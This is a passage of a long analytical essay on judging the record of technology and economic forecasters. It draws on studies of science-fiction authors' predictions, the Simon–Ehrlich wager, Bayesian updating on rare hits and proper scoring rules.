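The highest score comes from military technology. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts for 2020 that several authors had published in the 1990s. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on how one defines an accurate forecast. They also found a large difference between forecasts about gathering and processing information and those about other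 military technologies.

Kott and Perconti's sample is sound in one respect, because they selected forecasts by target year. But their figure needs some caution. Kott was formerly chief scientist of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory and Perconti its director, and they use the result to argue that forecasts should guide military research. Armies also pay for much of the technology that military writers predict. If a ministry reads that drones will be important and then buys them, the forecast comes true partly because the ministry acted on it.

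Karnofsky cited this study's accuracy figure of 76% and another study's figure of 37%. He had read only the abstracts, and said the figures are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) covered an earlier period and found that less than half of the predictions Americans had made about technology and its effects had come true or were coming true.

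| Scorer | Forecasts | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 "very likely" innovations, from one book of 1967 | about 45% |
| Arb, for Karnofsky | nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, at least 30 years ahead | 44% |
| Luu | futurists on Wikipedia's list, where he could give a percentage | 3% to 10% |
| Kott and Perconti | military technology, made in the 1990s for 2020 | 76% or better |
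| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | less than half |

These percentages can't serve as a single base rate for technological forecasts, because the scorers drew on different fields, allowed for different amounts of lateness, and disagreed about how to score forecasts that were nearly right.

### Forecasts that drop out after the list is made

A good sampling frame can still miss failures if many of its forecasts cannot be checked. Muehlhauser, who researched forecasting for Open Philanthropy, commissioned a study that shows how many forecasts can be lost this way. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, began with 17 documents that the foundation had chosen for their rigour and relevance. They included several United Nations studies, a Club of Rome report on limits to growth, and *The Year 2000*. She dropped one because it only repeated other people's forecasts.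 The remaining 16 yielded 769 forecasts of ten years or more. Of these, 761 were specific enough to assess, but her team could establish the outcomes of only 435. The team then excluded 12 outliers from the statistical analysis.

Because 43% of the assessable forecasts went unchecked, the overall hit rate could be far from the rate among the 435 that were checked. Suppose half of the 435 came true. The overall rate would be 29% if all the unchecked forecasts failed and 71% if they all succeeded. The true rate is probably well inside these limits, but the unchecked forecasts may differ from the others because people keep better records of some things, such as population, and because successful inventions leave more evidence than abandoned ones.

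Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A ten-year forecast could therefore be three years out and still pass, and a forecast made in 1967 for 2000 could be almost ten years out. All the forecasting methods did better than an uninformed guess, and analyses of trends did better than expert opinion. But Muehlhauser did not find the model of an uninformed guess convincing, so beating it is weak evidence of foresight.

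Vague forecasts drop out too, which helps the vaguest forecasters most. Luu could not score John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, or Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, because they had made too few predictions that could be checked. When he scored half of a book by the physicist Michio Kaku, he left out everything Kaku said "may" happen, since such a statement is true whatever happens. This is fair, but it lets a futurist avoid a bad score by never making a definite prediction. A judge should therefore report the share of forecasts that could not be scored alongside the share that came true.

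Arb kept many forecasts of this kind. In one from 1960, Clarke wrote that "we may one day have machines" that organize solid matter "from the atoms upwards". Arb's data file lists this as a correct prediction of 3D printing, although Clarke wrote "may", gave no date, and described something more ambitious than today's printers. Arb also marked as correct Clarke's remark that we should start worrying about a higher level of values for intelligent machines, and noted that it was "almost too vague to mean anything".

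The way Arb divided the text also affected the number of hits. In 1986 Clarke listed in one sentence the jobs that the descendants of factory robots would do by 2019. Arb divided the sentence into several forecasts and marked four correct: undersea exploration, heavy construction, fighting crime and inspecting nuclear plants. It marked "cybernetic companions" wrong. All of these depend on the same idea, that robots would move out of factories.

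### Whether the record is fine or poor

Karnofsky concluded that the record of the three novelists "looks ... fine", though he did not mean that they were reliable. He was answering people who think the distant future is too unpredictable to be worth forecasting, and he wanted to know how well thoughtful people do when they merely try. As far as he could tell, the three put very little effort into their forecasts, and they gave no probabilities. Even so, nearly half of their forecasts for thirty or more years ahead came true.

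Some of the correct forecasts are hard to dismiss as luck. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read passages from books. He also wrote that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be "in the works". A writer guessing at random should get far fewer than half of such detailed forecasts right.

Karnofsky also distinguishes how often forecasters were right from how confident they were. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates behind their 100 forecasts. Their second list, of 25 innovations, counts against the weaker readings of this that Muehlhauser considered. They called those innovations "substantially less likely" and described them as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between one to five and five to one mean probabilities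 between 17% and 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the first list were more than 83% likely. About 45% of the first list came true. Muehlhauser concluded that the two were hugely overconfident, and Karnofsky agreed that past forecasters often were. But Karnofsky still thinks a 45% hit rate on interesting predictions is useful to someone who knows to expect 45%.

Luu looked at much of the same evidence and thought the record was poor. Among the futurists he assessed himself, Kaku had a success rate of 3%, Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. He accused Karnofsky of overstating the novelists' success. Arb had sorted their forecasts into right, wrong, and "ambiguous or near miss", and Karnofsky left the last group out when he calculated his percentages. Luu thought near misses should count as misses. He also found passages scored as right that he would not have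 called predictions, including a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport.

Luu's more important objection is to excusing a forecaster's low accuracy because some of the bets were bold. Suppose one person makes 40 boring bets and gets 7 right. Another does the same but also makes 22 wild bets and gets none of them right. Luu would not praise the second person for decent accuracy given how wild the bets were, because none of the wild bets succeeded. A judge has to look at the hit rate among the bold forecasts separately.

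Arb's figures make this possible because its scorers rated each forecast's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Karnofsky published the results for all forecasts and for the difficult ones, rated 4 or 5. Subtracting the difficult forecasts from the total gives the results for the easier ones.

| Author | Difficult forecasts right | Easier forecasts right | All right | All right, if ambiguous ones count as misses |
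|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 10 of 21 (48%) | 13 of 31 (42%) | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 14 of 24 (58%) | 115 of 253 (45%) | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 1 of 17 (6%) | 18 of 43 (42%) | 32% | 28% |
| Together | 25 of 62 (40%) | 146 of 327 (45%) | 44% | 37% |

Counting every ambiguous forecast as a miss lowers the overall success rate from 44% to 37%. This is stricter than Luu's rule, since he would drop the truly ambiguous forecasts and count only the near misses as wrong. The change is too small to explain the gap between the three novelists and Luu's futurists, and Luu accepted that the novelists still come out well ahead. He would also have rejected or marked wrong many of the forecasts that Arb marked right, but nobody has rescored the whole set by his rules.

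Difficulty matters more. The three men did about equally well on the easier forecasts, and Heinlein's total is low almost entirely because he got only one of his 17 difficult forecasts right. He fits Luu's description of a forecaster whose hits are all boring, unlike Asimov and Clarke, who did at least as well on their difficult forecasts as on their easier ones.

That result is slightly suspicious, since difficult forecasts ought to fail more often. There were so few of them that chance could explain it. Hindsight could too, because Arb's scorers rated difficulty more than half a century after many of the forecasts were made, and a forecast that matches the modern world in detail may look prescient just because it came true. Karnofsky also disputed Arb's decision to lower one of Clarke's forecasts, about instant contact by satellite from anywhere on Earth, from difficult to "speculative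 but on trend". He called Clarke's forecasts in general "pretty nonobvious", but Arb rated fewer than a tenth of them difficult.

People also disagree about how to score individual forecasts. Heinlein predicted that a multiple electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a continent-wide radar net. Arb at first marked this correct because of autopilots and an American airborne command post. A reader thought it was plainly wrong and objected, and the person who had collected the data agreed to change the score to ambiguous. An earlier critic, Justin Rye, had found Heinlein's forecasts for 2000 laughably inaccurate, but the novelist John C. Wright reviewed the same forecasts in *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions* and called them "both bold and accurate" on the whole.

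Arb offered readers $5 for every cell of its data that it changed because of their corrections, which gave its critics a reason to check the scores. Language models may make such checks less work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave OpenAI's o1, a long-superseded model, a newspaper article by Asimov from which Arb had taken 14 forecasts. The model found 10 of them and gave 7 of those the same score as Arb. Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the model's generally harsher marks closer to Arb's, so this agreement doesn't independently confirm Arb's scores. But a method that takes little work would let researchers score hundreds of forgotten authors instead of three famous ones.

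Neither Karnofsky nor Luu has a good baseline. Tetlock could calculate one because he gave his experts a fixed set of answers. If a question has three possible answers, a random guess is right a third of the time. Old forecasts rarely come with a fixed set of answers. Muehlhauser suggests comparing them with a poll of educated people taken at the time, or with a simple extension of the existing trend, but such comparisons seldom exist. Without a baseline, the verdicts "fine" and "poor" reflect how hard each reader thinks the forecasts were.

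The evidence supports a narrower conclusion on each side. Karnofsky has good grounds to reject the idea that forecasts thirty years ahead are worthless, and Luu has good grounds to say that a reputation as a futurist is no reason to believe someone. Heinlein's record on difficult forecasts and Kurzweil's record on Wikipedia's list both suggest that a person's overall hit rate is a poor guide to whether their bold claims will prove right. Asimov may be an exception, but he is one of three authors, and the evidence for him is 21 difficult forecasts.

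Luu also tried to explain why some people predict better than others. All the futurists on his list did badly, so he needed good forecasters for comparison. He used the programmer Steve Yegge, the economist Bryan Caplan, and Microsoft's leaders from about 1990 to 1997, and admits that he picked them from memory. He concluded that good forecasters know their subject deeply, while bad ones apply a few big ideas to everything.

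The choice of Microsoft shows why selecting examples from memory is risky. Its executives' memos became public through a legal case that probably would not have arisen if the company had been less powerful. Companies that planned just as carefully and failed may have left similar memos that never became public. The dates chosen also make the executives' record look better, because they exclude Steve Ballmer's later prediction that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market. Luu himself mentions that forecast as a failure by people with equally good information.

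Yegge is a better case because Luu says he kept making accurate predictions after Luu first noticed him, and those later predictions can't have influenced the original choice. But Wise compared experts and non-experts over fifty years of American forecasts and found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. The two findings may be compatible, because Yegge and the Microsoft executives had inside information from large technology companies as well as expertise. Still, Wise's comparison is the better test of expertise, because Luu already believed his contrast group was good.

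### Collecting the mistaken sceptics

People who defend bold bets often quote experts who dismissed an invention that later succeeded, such as Ballmer on the iPhone. Collections of these quotations select forecasts that failed, while lists of prophecies select forecasts that came true, but both make bold bets look good. The collections leave out the sceptics who were right, because few readers remember the inventions those sceptics dismissed.

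Suppose inventors propose 1,000 new technologies, of which 50 eventually succeed. Experts dismiss 30 of the 50 successes and 900 of the 950 failures. Someone who looks only at the successes will find that the experts dismissed 60% of them, which makes expert opinion look worse than a coin toss. But an investor needs to know how often a dismissed technology succeeds. Of the 930 technologies the experts dismissed, 30 succeeded (3%), compared with 20 of the 70 they did not dismiss (29%). An investor who read only about the experts' mistakes might back a technology because they had dismissed it, even though the technologies they did not dismiss succeeded about nine times as often.

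General impressions of history have the same problem. *Futurism's Track Record* argues that informed opinion at any time "almost always massively underestimates" what will become technically possible. Its author had tracked down many old predictions, but had also read histories of invention, which are mostly about inventions that worked. In the comments, a reader cited Paul Milo's *Your Flying Car Awaits* for the view that forecasters are more often too optimistic than too cautious. Milo's book is a collection of predictions that went wrong, so it is selective too. Muehlhauser observed that in most arguments about long-range forecasting, each side lists the examples that suit it.

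Investors keep similar lists of their own mistakes. Bessemer Venture Partners, an American venture capital firm, publishes an "anti-portfolio" of successful companies that it turned down, including Apple and Google. The list is self-deprecating and honest, but it leaves out the rejected companies that failed, so a reader could easily conclude that the firm should have invested more often.

Whether that is true depends on the companies missing from the list. Suppose a firm turns down 1,000 start-ups that each wanted $1 million. Five would have returned $100 million each, 45 would have returned $2 million each, and the rest nothing. Funding them all would have cost $1 billion and returned $590 million, so the firm was right to refuse them as a group, even though its anti-portfolio would show five companies that would have returned a hundred times the stake. If those five had returned $300 million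 each, the total would have been $1.59 billion, and refusing the group would have been a mistake. A list of only the five winners would look much the same in both cases.

A fair comparison has to include the cautious forecasts that came true. Wise compared the two kinds and found that predictions of no change were neither significantly more nor significantly less accurate than predictions of change. Caplan's record is more favourable to scepticism. He reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly against people who had made extreme claims. But he chose which claims to bet against, and he only narrowly won his bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, as Britain left in January of that year. Luu also pointed out that Caplan's method can't identify a major change until it is already very likely.

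A commenter on Karnofsky's post proposed judging forecasters and sceptics on the same set of forecasts. For each forecast, one would find out what sceptics said at the time and check whether they were right, and for the right reasons. An investment firm could do something similar by recording every company it turns down, and why, then looking up all of them ten years later.

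## How much one spectacular hit says about the person who called it

Some forecasters owe their reputation to one correct call that hardly anyone else made, such as predicting a stock-market crash or the success of an odd new product. To judge such a call, it helps to know how many people were making equally unlikely ones. If 500 people each predict a different event, and each event independently has a 1-in-100 chance of happening, about five of them will be right by luck. The chance that at least one will be right is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99%, even though the odds against each person are 99 to 1.

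People who make more predictions are more likely to build an impressive record by luck. If 500 people each make 20 predictions, each with a 1% chance of coming true, about eight people will be right at least twice without any skill. These figures assume the events are independent, but many forecasters share the same few hopes and worries. If all 500 predict the same crash, there is a 99% chance that nobody is right.

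The online magazine Cato Unbound remarked that pundits make so many predictions that "a few are bound to be bull's eyes". *Inside the Paradox of Predictions* (2011) quotes a Boston Globe article saying that somebody will have foreseen almost any extraordinary event, even if that person has seldom been right about anything else. The public then hears mainly from the people who were right. The economist Steven Levitt explained on the Freakonomics radio show that people who foresaw the financial crisis keep reminding everyone, while nobody gains much by publishing a list of someone else's failures. His mother predicted a stock-market crash every year for 15 years and was right twice. She talked about those two years, and he had to remind her of the other 13.

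### What the misses add

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability from new evidence, shows how much a hit should change a judge's opinion of the person who predicted it. Suppose 5% of the people who predict 1-in-100 events are skilled and get 10% of them right, while the other 95% guess and get 1% right. If 1,000 people make one prediction each, the 50 skilled people will have 5 hits between them on average, and the 950 guessers will have 9.5. A hit on a single known prediction therefore raises the chance that the person who made it is skilled from 5% to 5 in 14.5, or about 34%.

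Now suppose the judge knows the person made 20 predictions and exactly one came true. A skilled person has a 27% chance of this record (20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹), and a guesser has a 17% chance (20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹). A skilled person is only 1.6 times as likely to produce it, so the chance that the person is skilled rises from 5% to 8%.

In both cases, the hit multiplies the odds of skill by 10, because a skilled person is ten times as likely to score one. Each miss multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91. One miss therefore changes the odds little, but 19 multiply them by 0.16, and about 24 cancel the hit.

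| What the judge knows | Chance that the person is skilled |
|---|---|
| nothing yet | 5% |
| 1 hit in 1 prediction | 34% |
| 2 hits in 2 predictions | 84% |
| 1 hit in 20 predictions | 8% |
| 2 hits in 20 predictions | 49% |
| no hits in 20 predictions | 0.8% |
| at least 1 hit in 20 predictions, exact number unknown | 20% |
| at least 1 hit in 200 predictions, exact number unknown | 6% |

A judge who hears about a hit but not about the misses is often in the situation shown in the last row. Almost anyone who makes 200 such predictions will get at least one right, so a hit from someone who made that many is almost no evidence of skill.

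The percentages depend on the assumed share of skilled people. If one person in 200 is skilled, a hit on a single known prediction raises the chance that the person who made it is skilled to only 5%. They also depend on using the right base rate for the hits. Someone who predicts a crash every year will predict every crash, so if the market crashed only in the two years when Levitt's mother was right, her two hits are no evidence of skill.

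### Why poor forecasters call more of the big events

Business-school professors Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event may even be a sign of poor judgment. As NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarizes their reasoning, extreme outcomes are very rare, so managers who consider all the available information seldom predict them. People who overreact to signals or trust their gut predict them much more often.

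In a simplified example with invented numbers, Carol and Dan forecast the sales of 10,000 new gadgets, on a scale where the average gadget scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. About 228 gadgets will score above 2, which counts as a big success. Before the launch, both see the result of a small trial of each gadget, which equals the gadget's true score plus a random error with the same standard deviation. Because half the variance in the trial results comes from error, the best forecast is half the trial result. Carol uses that forecast, while Dan uses the full trial result.

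Carol predicts a big success only when the trial result is above 4, which happens about 23 times, and she is right about 14 times. Dan predicts one whenever the result is above 2, which happens about 786 times, and he is right about 145 times. His average squared error over all the gadgets is twice hers, but he has ten times as many spectacular hits. A journalist who picked one of their hits at random and interviewed the person who called it would interview Dan 91% of the time. Carol's predictions of big successes are right 61% of the time, compared with 18% for Dan's, but the journalist can't learn this from a single hit.

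Denrell and Fang found results consistent with their model in two laboratory experiments. According to Warwick Business School, where Denrell then taught, the participants who made the wild predictions tended to be nonconformists with a high tolerance for risk.

Denrell and Fang also tested the idea on professional economists, using seven of the Wall Street Journal's six-monthly surveys, from July 2002 to July 2005. In each survey, about 50 economists forecast inflation, interest rates and similar figures. Denrell and Fang treated an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast, according to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall.

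One analyst correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, but had by far the worst record. In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) put that analyst's average error at 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the others. Denrell also described Sung Won Sohn, who came closest to the actual figures in the final period. Sohn forecast high inflation when most economists expected it to be low, and credited his forecast to a visit to a Californian jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for a $250 pair. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

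The surveys cover only three years of one country's economy, a short time to judge economists. They end well before the 2008 crisis, so Denrell and Fang did not test the people who became famous for predicting it. A few huge misses may also account for much of the worst analyst's average error. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors of expert forecasts appear to be very heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases make up much of the total. The average of such errors may never converge, however many forecasts one adds. Comparing the forecasters' median errors too would show how much the result depends on outliers.

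A reviewer at Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, criticized the study's short, old sample and its measure of success. Denrell and Fang found a correlation of 0.53 between their measure of accurate extreme forecasts and a forecaster's average error. The reviewer thought chance alone would produce this correlation, because people whose forecasts are often far from the average will often be far from the outcome too.

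This is largely true, but it is also Denrell and Fang's explanation of why the famous callers do badly. The more serious limitation is that the correlation doesn't compare people who made the same number of extreme forecasts. If two analysts each made 20 such forecasts and one got six right while the other got one, the first is probably better. A hit can count against a forecaster only when the judge doesn't know how many extreme calls that person makes, because the hit then suggests a habit of making them. If the judge has the whole record, a hit can only improve the forecaster's standing.

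So Denrell went too far when he said in the interview that successful bold predictions don't signal competence "at all", and that even two successes are more likely to be a fluke. On the table's assumptions, a forecaster with two hits in 20 predictions has a 49% chance of being skilled, which roughly agrees with him, but one with two hits in two predictions has an 84% chance. His advice is suited to cases where we can see the hits but have to guess at the misses.

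Incentives, as well as overreaction, may lead forecasters to make extreme forecasts. Levitt pointed out that nobody gets on television by saying that next year will be like this one, so forecasters have good reason to exaggerate. Denrell said he chose the Wall Street Journal's forecasters because they had no incentive to be optimistic. But *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004), a study of the same newspaper's panel, cites work suggesting that professionals may gain from making more extreme forecasts than accuracy alone would justify. If so, some of the panel's worst forecasters may have had better judgment than their forecasts showed. An investor who has only their published forecasts should discount them whatever the cause.

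### When the top performer is less skilled than the next tier

Luck can also distort rankings of successful people in fields other than forecasting. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 2012 model by Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which the most successful people are, on average, less skilled than those just below them. Results in the model depend on skill and on how strongly early success leads to more success, as when people buy a song because others are talking about it. The people at the top have usually competed for a long time, so they differ little in skill. They differ much more in how strongly their early luck led to more success, which determines who comes first.

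Suppose half of 1,000 companies are well run. Of the 1,000, 900 sell in steady markets, where well-run companies grow by 20% a year on average and badly run ones by 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The other 100 sell in markets where fashion decides everything. Their growth averages 10% with a standard deviation of 30 points, however well they are run. If growth follows a bell curve in each group, the results are:

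| Annual growth | Companies | Share that are well run |
|---|---|---|
| above 50% | about 9 | 50% |
| 30% to 50% | about 26 | 69% |
| 20% to 30% | about 237 | 93% |

All nine of the fastest-growing companies come from the fashion-driven markets, so their success is no evidence of good management. Someone studying how to run a company would learn more from companies growing by 20% to 30%.

Liu and Tsay illustrate the effect with 8,297 acts that appeared on the American Billboard singles chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 saw their next single peak between 40 and 45 on average. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 did best with their next single on average, so a record company should have preferred to sign them. Liu and Tsay cite the Korean singer PSY, whose "Gangnam Style" video spread far more widely than anyone had expected, as an example of an unrepeatable success.

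An ordinary return towards the average would explain why top-20 acts did worse with their next single, but not why they then did worse than acts that had ranked below them. That reversal requires luck to have played a larger part at the very top. It needn't happen in every field. In an exploratory survey of academic papers, Liu and Tsay found a dip in the middle of the citation range instead of at the top. Moderately highly cited papers, particularly in management, could have less impact than papers with fewer citations.

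How much luck matters depends on how variable the results are. Denrell contrasts start-ups with sprinting, where nobody reaches an Olympic final without great ability, and with retail, where he thinks people have to be very good to succeed. Liu and Tsay also describe a 1991 model by the organization theorist James March, in which many firms compete for first place. The more firms there are, the more likely the winner is to be the one with the most variable results, even if its average result is poor. So in a technology market with thousands of start-ups, strong word of mouth and one dominant winner, the winner's founder may well be less able than the founders of several solid but less famous companies.

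### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to look up old forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed that this habit can make a deliberately bad forecaster look better than a perfect one. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each made up of a part that a well-informed forecaster could know and a part that nobody could. The knowable part accounted for a third of the variance. They then compared three forecasters:

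- The perfect forecaster knows the knowable part and forecasts exactly that.
- The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run average, which is 0, and always forecasts it.
- The extremist knows as much as the perfect forecaster but always adds 2.5.

Lerch and colleagues calculated each forecaster's mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome, first for all outcomes and then for the highest 5% alone.

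| Forecaster | Error on all outcomes | Error on the top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's overall error is about four times the perfect forecaster's, but the extremist is slightly closer on the top 5% of outcomes. Very high outcomes usually depend heavily on the part that nobody could know. The average outcome in the top 5% is about 2.06, and the knowable part is only about a third of that, or 0.69. The perfect forecaster is therefore about 1.4 too low on average, while the extremist forecasts 0.69 + 2.5, or 3.19, which is about 1.1 too high. The extremist does better here because scoring only the top 5% selects the cases where adding 2.5 does the least harm, not because the method has improved.

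Big Think's *Why Do Economic Forecasters Still Have Jobs?* describes Fosler, an economist on the Wall Street Journal's panel whose constant bias brought her some big wins and a big loss. Her overall record was little better than random guessing. The article suggests the wins probably helped her credibility more than the loss hurt it.

The public ignores an honest forecaster's accurate forecasts of ordinary years but may punish a failure to foresee a disaster. After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, killed 309 people, a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for involuntary manslaughter. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence of two years for the official. If people examine forecasts only after disasters, a forecaster's safest course is to predict a disaster every time.

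### Scoring every forecast

Sorting forecasts by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened avoids this problem. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, illustrates this with a supermarket. If a manager looks only at products that sold nothing on a given day, every forecast will seem too high, because no forecast of average sales can be below zero. Among the best-selling products, good forecasts will tend to seem too low. The manager should instead take all the products forecast to sell about ten and check whether they sold about ten on average. Similarly, testing an economist's calibration means collecting every year for which the economist gave a 10% chance of a financial crisis, whether or not a crisis came.

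A judge can compare forecasters using a proper scoring rule, which grades probability forecasts so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. One such rule, the logarithmic score, penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Suppose she believes that a new battery has a 10% chance of reaching the market by a certain date. With natural logarithms, her expected penalty is 0.33 if she says 10%, 0.44 if she says 30% and 0.69 if she says 50%. She does best by saying 10% as long as the judge scores the forecast whether or not the battery arrives by that date. If the judge scores it only when the battery arrives, she can avoid any penalty by saying 100%.

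Logarithmic scores also show why a bold call can deserve a lot of credit. Suppose other experts give each of several inventions a 1% chance of arriving by a stated date, and one forecaster gives each a higher chance. The forecaster's lead is the experts' penalty minus the forecaster's, so a positive lead means the forecaster did better.

| Forecaster's stated chance | Lead after one hit | Lead after one miss | Lead after 1 hit and 19 misses | Hit rate needed to match the experts |
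|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.30 | −0.10 | +0.49 | 4% |
| 40% | +3.69 | −0.50 | −5.83 | 12% |
| 90% | +4.50 | −2.29 | −39.06 | 34% |

Suppose a forecaster gives an invention a 40% chance of success and experts give it 1%. If this is the only dated forecast she publishes and it comes true, the result favours her probability over theirs by 40 to 1. That is strong evidence that she understood this invention better, and a judge who dismissed it as luck would be ignoring that evidence. But if she makes 20 such forecasts, she needs at least three hits to come out ahead of the experts, because on a logarithmic scale each hit helps her about seven times as much as each miss hurts her.

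A more confident forecast gains more when it is right and loses more when it is wrong. With one hit in 20, a forecaster who said 10% each time beats the experts, but one who said 90% each time falls far behind them. The first forecaster's lead of 0.49 is the natural logarithm of 1.6, the factor by which one hit in 20 favoured skill in the earlier example. The two calculations agree because they compare the same probabilities, 10% and 1%.

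Another proper scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It penalizes overconfidence less than the logarithmic score does, since its maximum penalty is 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty for giving no chance to something that happens is infinite. But it hardly distinguishes a person who gave an eventual success a 1-in-100 chance (a penalty of 0.980) from one who gave it 1 in 1,000 (0.998). The logarithmic score is better for very unlikely inventions, where that difference can matter a great deal.

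A judge who still cares more about extreme events than ordinary ones can use the weighted scoring rules that Lerch and colleagues discuss. These put extra emphasis on extremes while still giving forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. For a numerical forecast, such as the number of electric aircraft in service by 2040, the judge first chooses several thresholds, perhaps 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The forecaster states the chance of exceeding each one, and the judge gives every answer a Brier score and counts the answer for 10,000 more heavily. The judge has to fix the weights in advance and score all the answers even if almost no aircraft enter service. But weighting isn't always an improvement. Lerch and colleagues argue from a classic theorem on statistical tests that the ordinary logarithmic score gives a better test of whether two forecasters differ in accuracy.

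Most famous predictions come without probabilities, so judges often can't score them. FT Alphaville suggests looking at the reasoning behind a forecast. In a 2006 speech to the International Monetary Fund, the economist Nouriel Roubini argued that a housing collapse would spread to the wider financial system. FT Alphaville thought the argument would have been valuable even if he had been wrong about how severe the recession would be. It is better evidence of understanding than Sohn's visit to a jeans factory, because other economists could check each step before the crisis. But hindsight bias may make the speech seem more convincing now, so the opinions of those who heard it in 2006 would be more useful.

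FT Alphaville also describes the "40 per cent rule", the trick of giving a dramatic event a 40% chance. If the event happens, the forecaster seems to have foreseen it, and if it doesn't, the forecaster can say they thought it less likely than not. One such forecast is almost impossible to fault, but if a forecaster makes 50 of them, about 20 of the events should happen.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

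The best-known bet about the future of natural resources shows how hard it is to learn much from one result, even when both sides agree on the terms beforehand. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that the inflation-adjusted prices of raw materials would fall. He let his opponents choose the materials and any period longer than a year. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had warned that a growing population would exhaust the world's resources, accepted with two colleagues. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the same amounts cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay him.

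The world's population grew by about 800 million during the decade, but the inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon's prediction came true, and nobody can accuse him of moving the target, since his opponents had chosen it. It is harder to say whether he had judged the odds well, because the prices of the five metals tend to rise and fall together with the world economy, so the wager was closer to one observation than to five.

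In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), Katherine Kiel and two co-authors reran the wager over other ten-year periods since 1900 to check how much luck was involved. Ehrlich would have won about 60% of them. This suggests Simon was fortunate in his decade, but it is weak evidence that Ehrlich had the better side of the bet, because the periods overlap heavily and a little over a century contains only about ten separate decades. A fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten tosses 38% of the time.

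The reruns also allow a rough estimate of how much Simon's victory should have changed anyone's mind. Suppose a neutral observer thought Simon had an 80% chance of winning if his theory was right and a 40% chance if it was wrong. His victory was twice as likely if the theory was right, so an observer who was 50% confident in the theory before the bet should have been 67% confident after he won.

Simon's defenders reply that metal prices should be compared with wages, not adjusted for inflation. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy made that comparison in *Luck or Insight?* (2020) and found that Simon would have won most of the ten-year periods. If, after inflation, a metal's price rises by 10% and wages rise by 20%, a worker needs about 8% less time to earn the same amount of metal. Measured in hours of work, Simon would win that decade even though Ehrlich would win it under the original terms.

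Simon compared the price of copper with wages in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), long before the wager ended, so this comparison doesn't raise the usual suspicion of a yardstick chosen after the result. The wage figures support his broader claim that people would find resources easier to afford. They don't show that he judged the odds of the wager well, because wages weren't part of its terms. Wages can also rise for reasons unrelated to mining, so a metal could become harder to extract and still take fewer hours of work to buy.

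Ehrlich and Simon both thought their argument was about much more than five metals. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that Simon was right about human ingenuity and the supply of food and energy, but wrong to claim that cleaner air and water confirmed his theories, because those improvements came partly from regulations that Ehrlich and others had campaigned for. The historian Paul Sabin, quoted in the essay, said that sparring partners ideally sharpen each other's arguments, but that with these two "the opposite happened". Each became more dogmatic as he gathered more information for his own side.

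In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new set of bets on 15 trends, including global temperature and the amount of farmland per person. Simon declined, because he wanted to bet on human welfare and most of the trends described the state of the environment.

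## Adding up a portfolio in which most bets lose

Many technology investors expect most of their bets to fail and rely on a few large successes to pay for the rest. Suppose one of them puts the same amount into each of 100 start-ups, with these results:

| Multiple | Bets | Stakes returned | Share of all money returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| 1x | 25 | 25 | 17% |
| 3x | 10 | 30 | 21% |
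| 10x | 4 | 40 | 28% |
| 50x | 1 | 50 | 34% |
| All | 100 | 145 | 100% |

The investor gets back 145 stakes for the 100 invested, or 1.45x. The public hears mostly about the 15 companies that made a profit, which returned 8x on average. One company accounts for the portfolio's entire profit, because the other 99 bets together returned only 95 stakes, or 0.96x.

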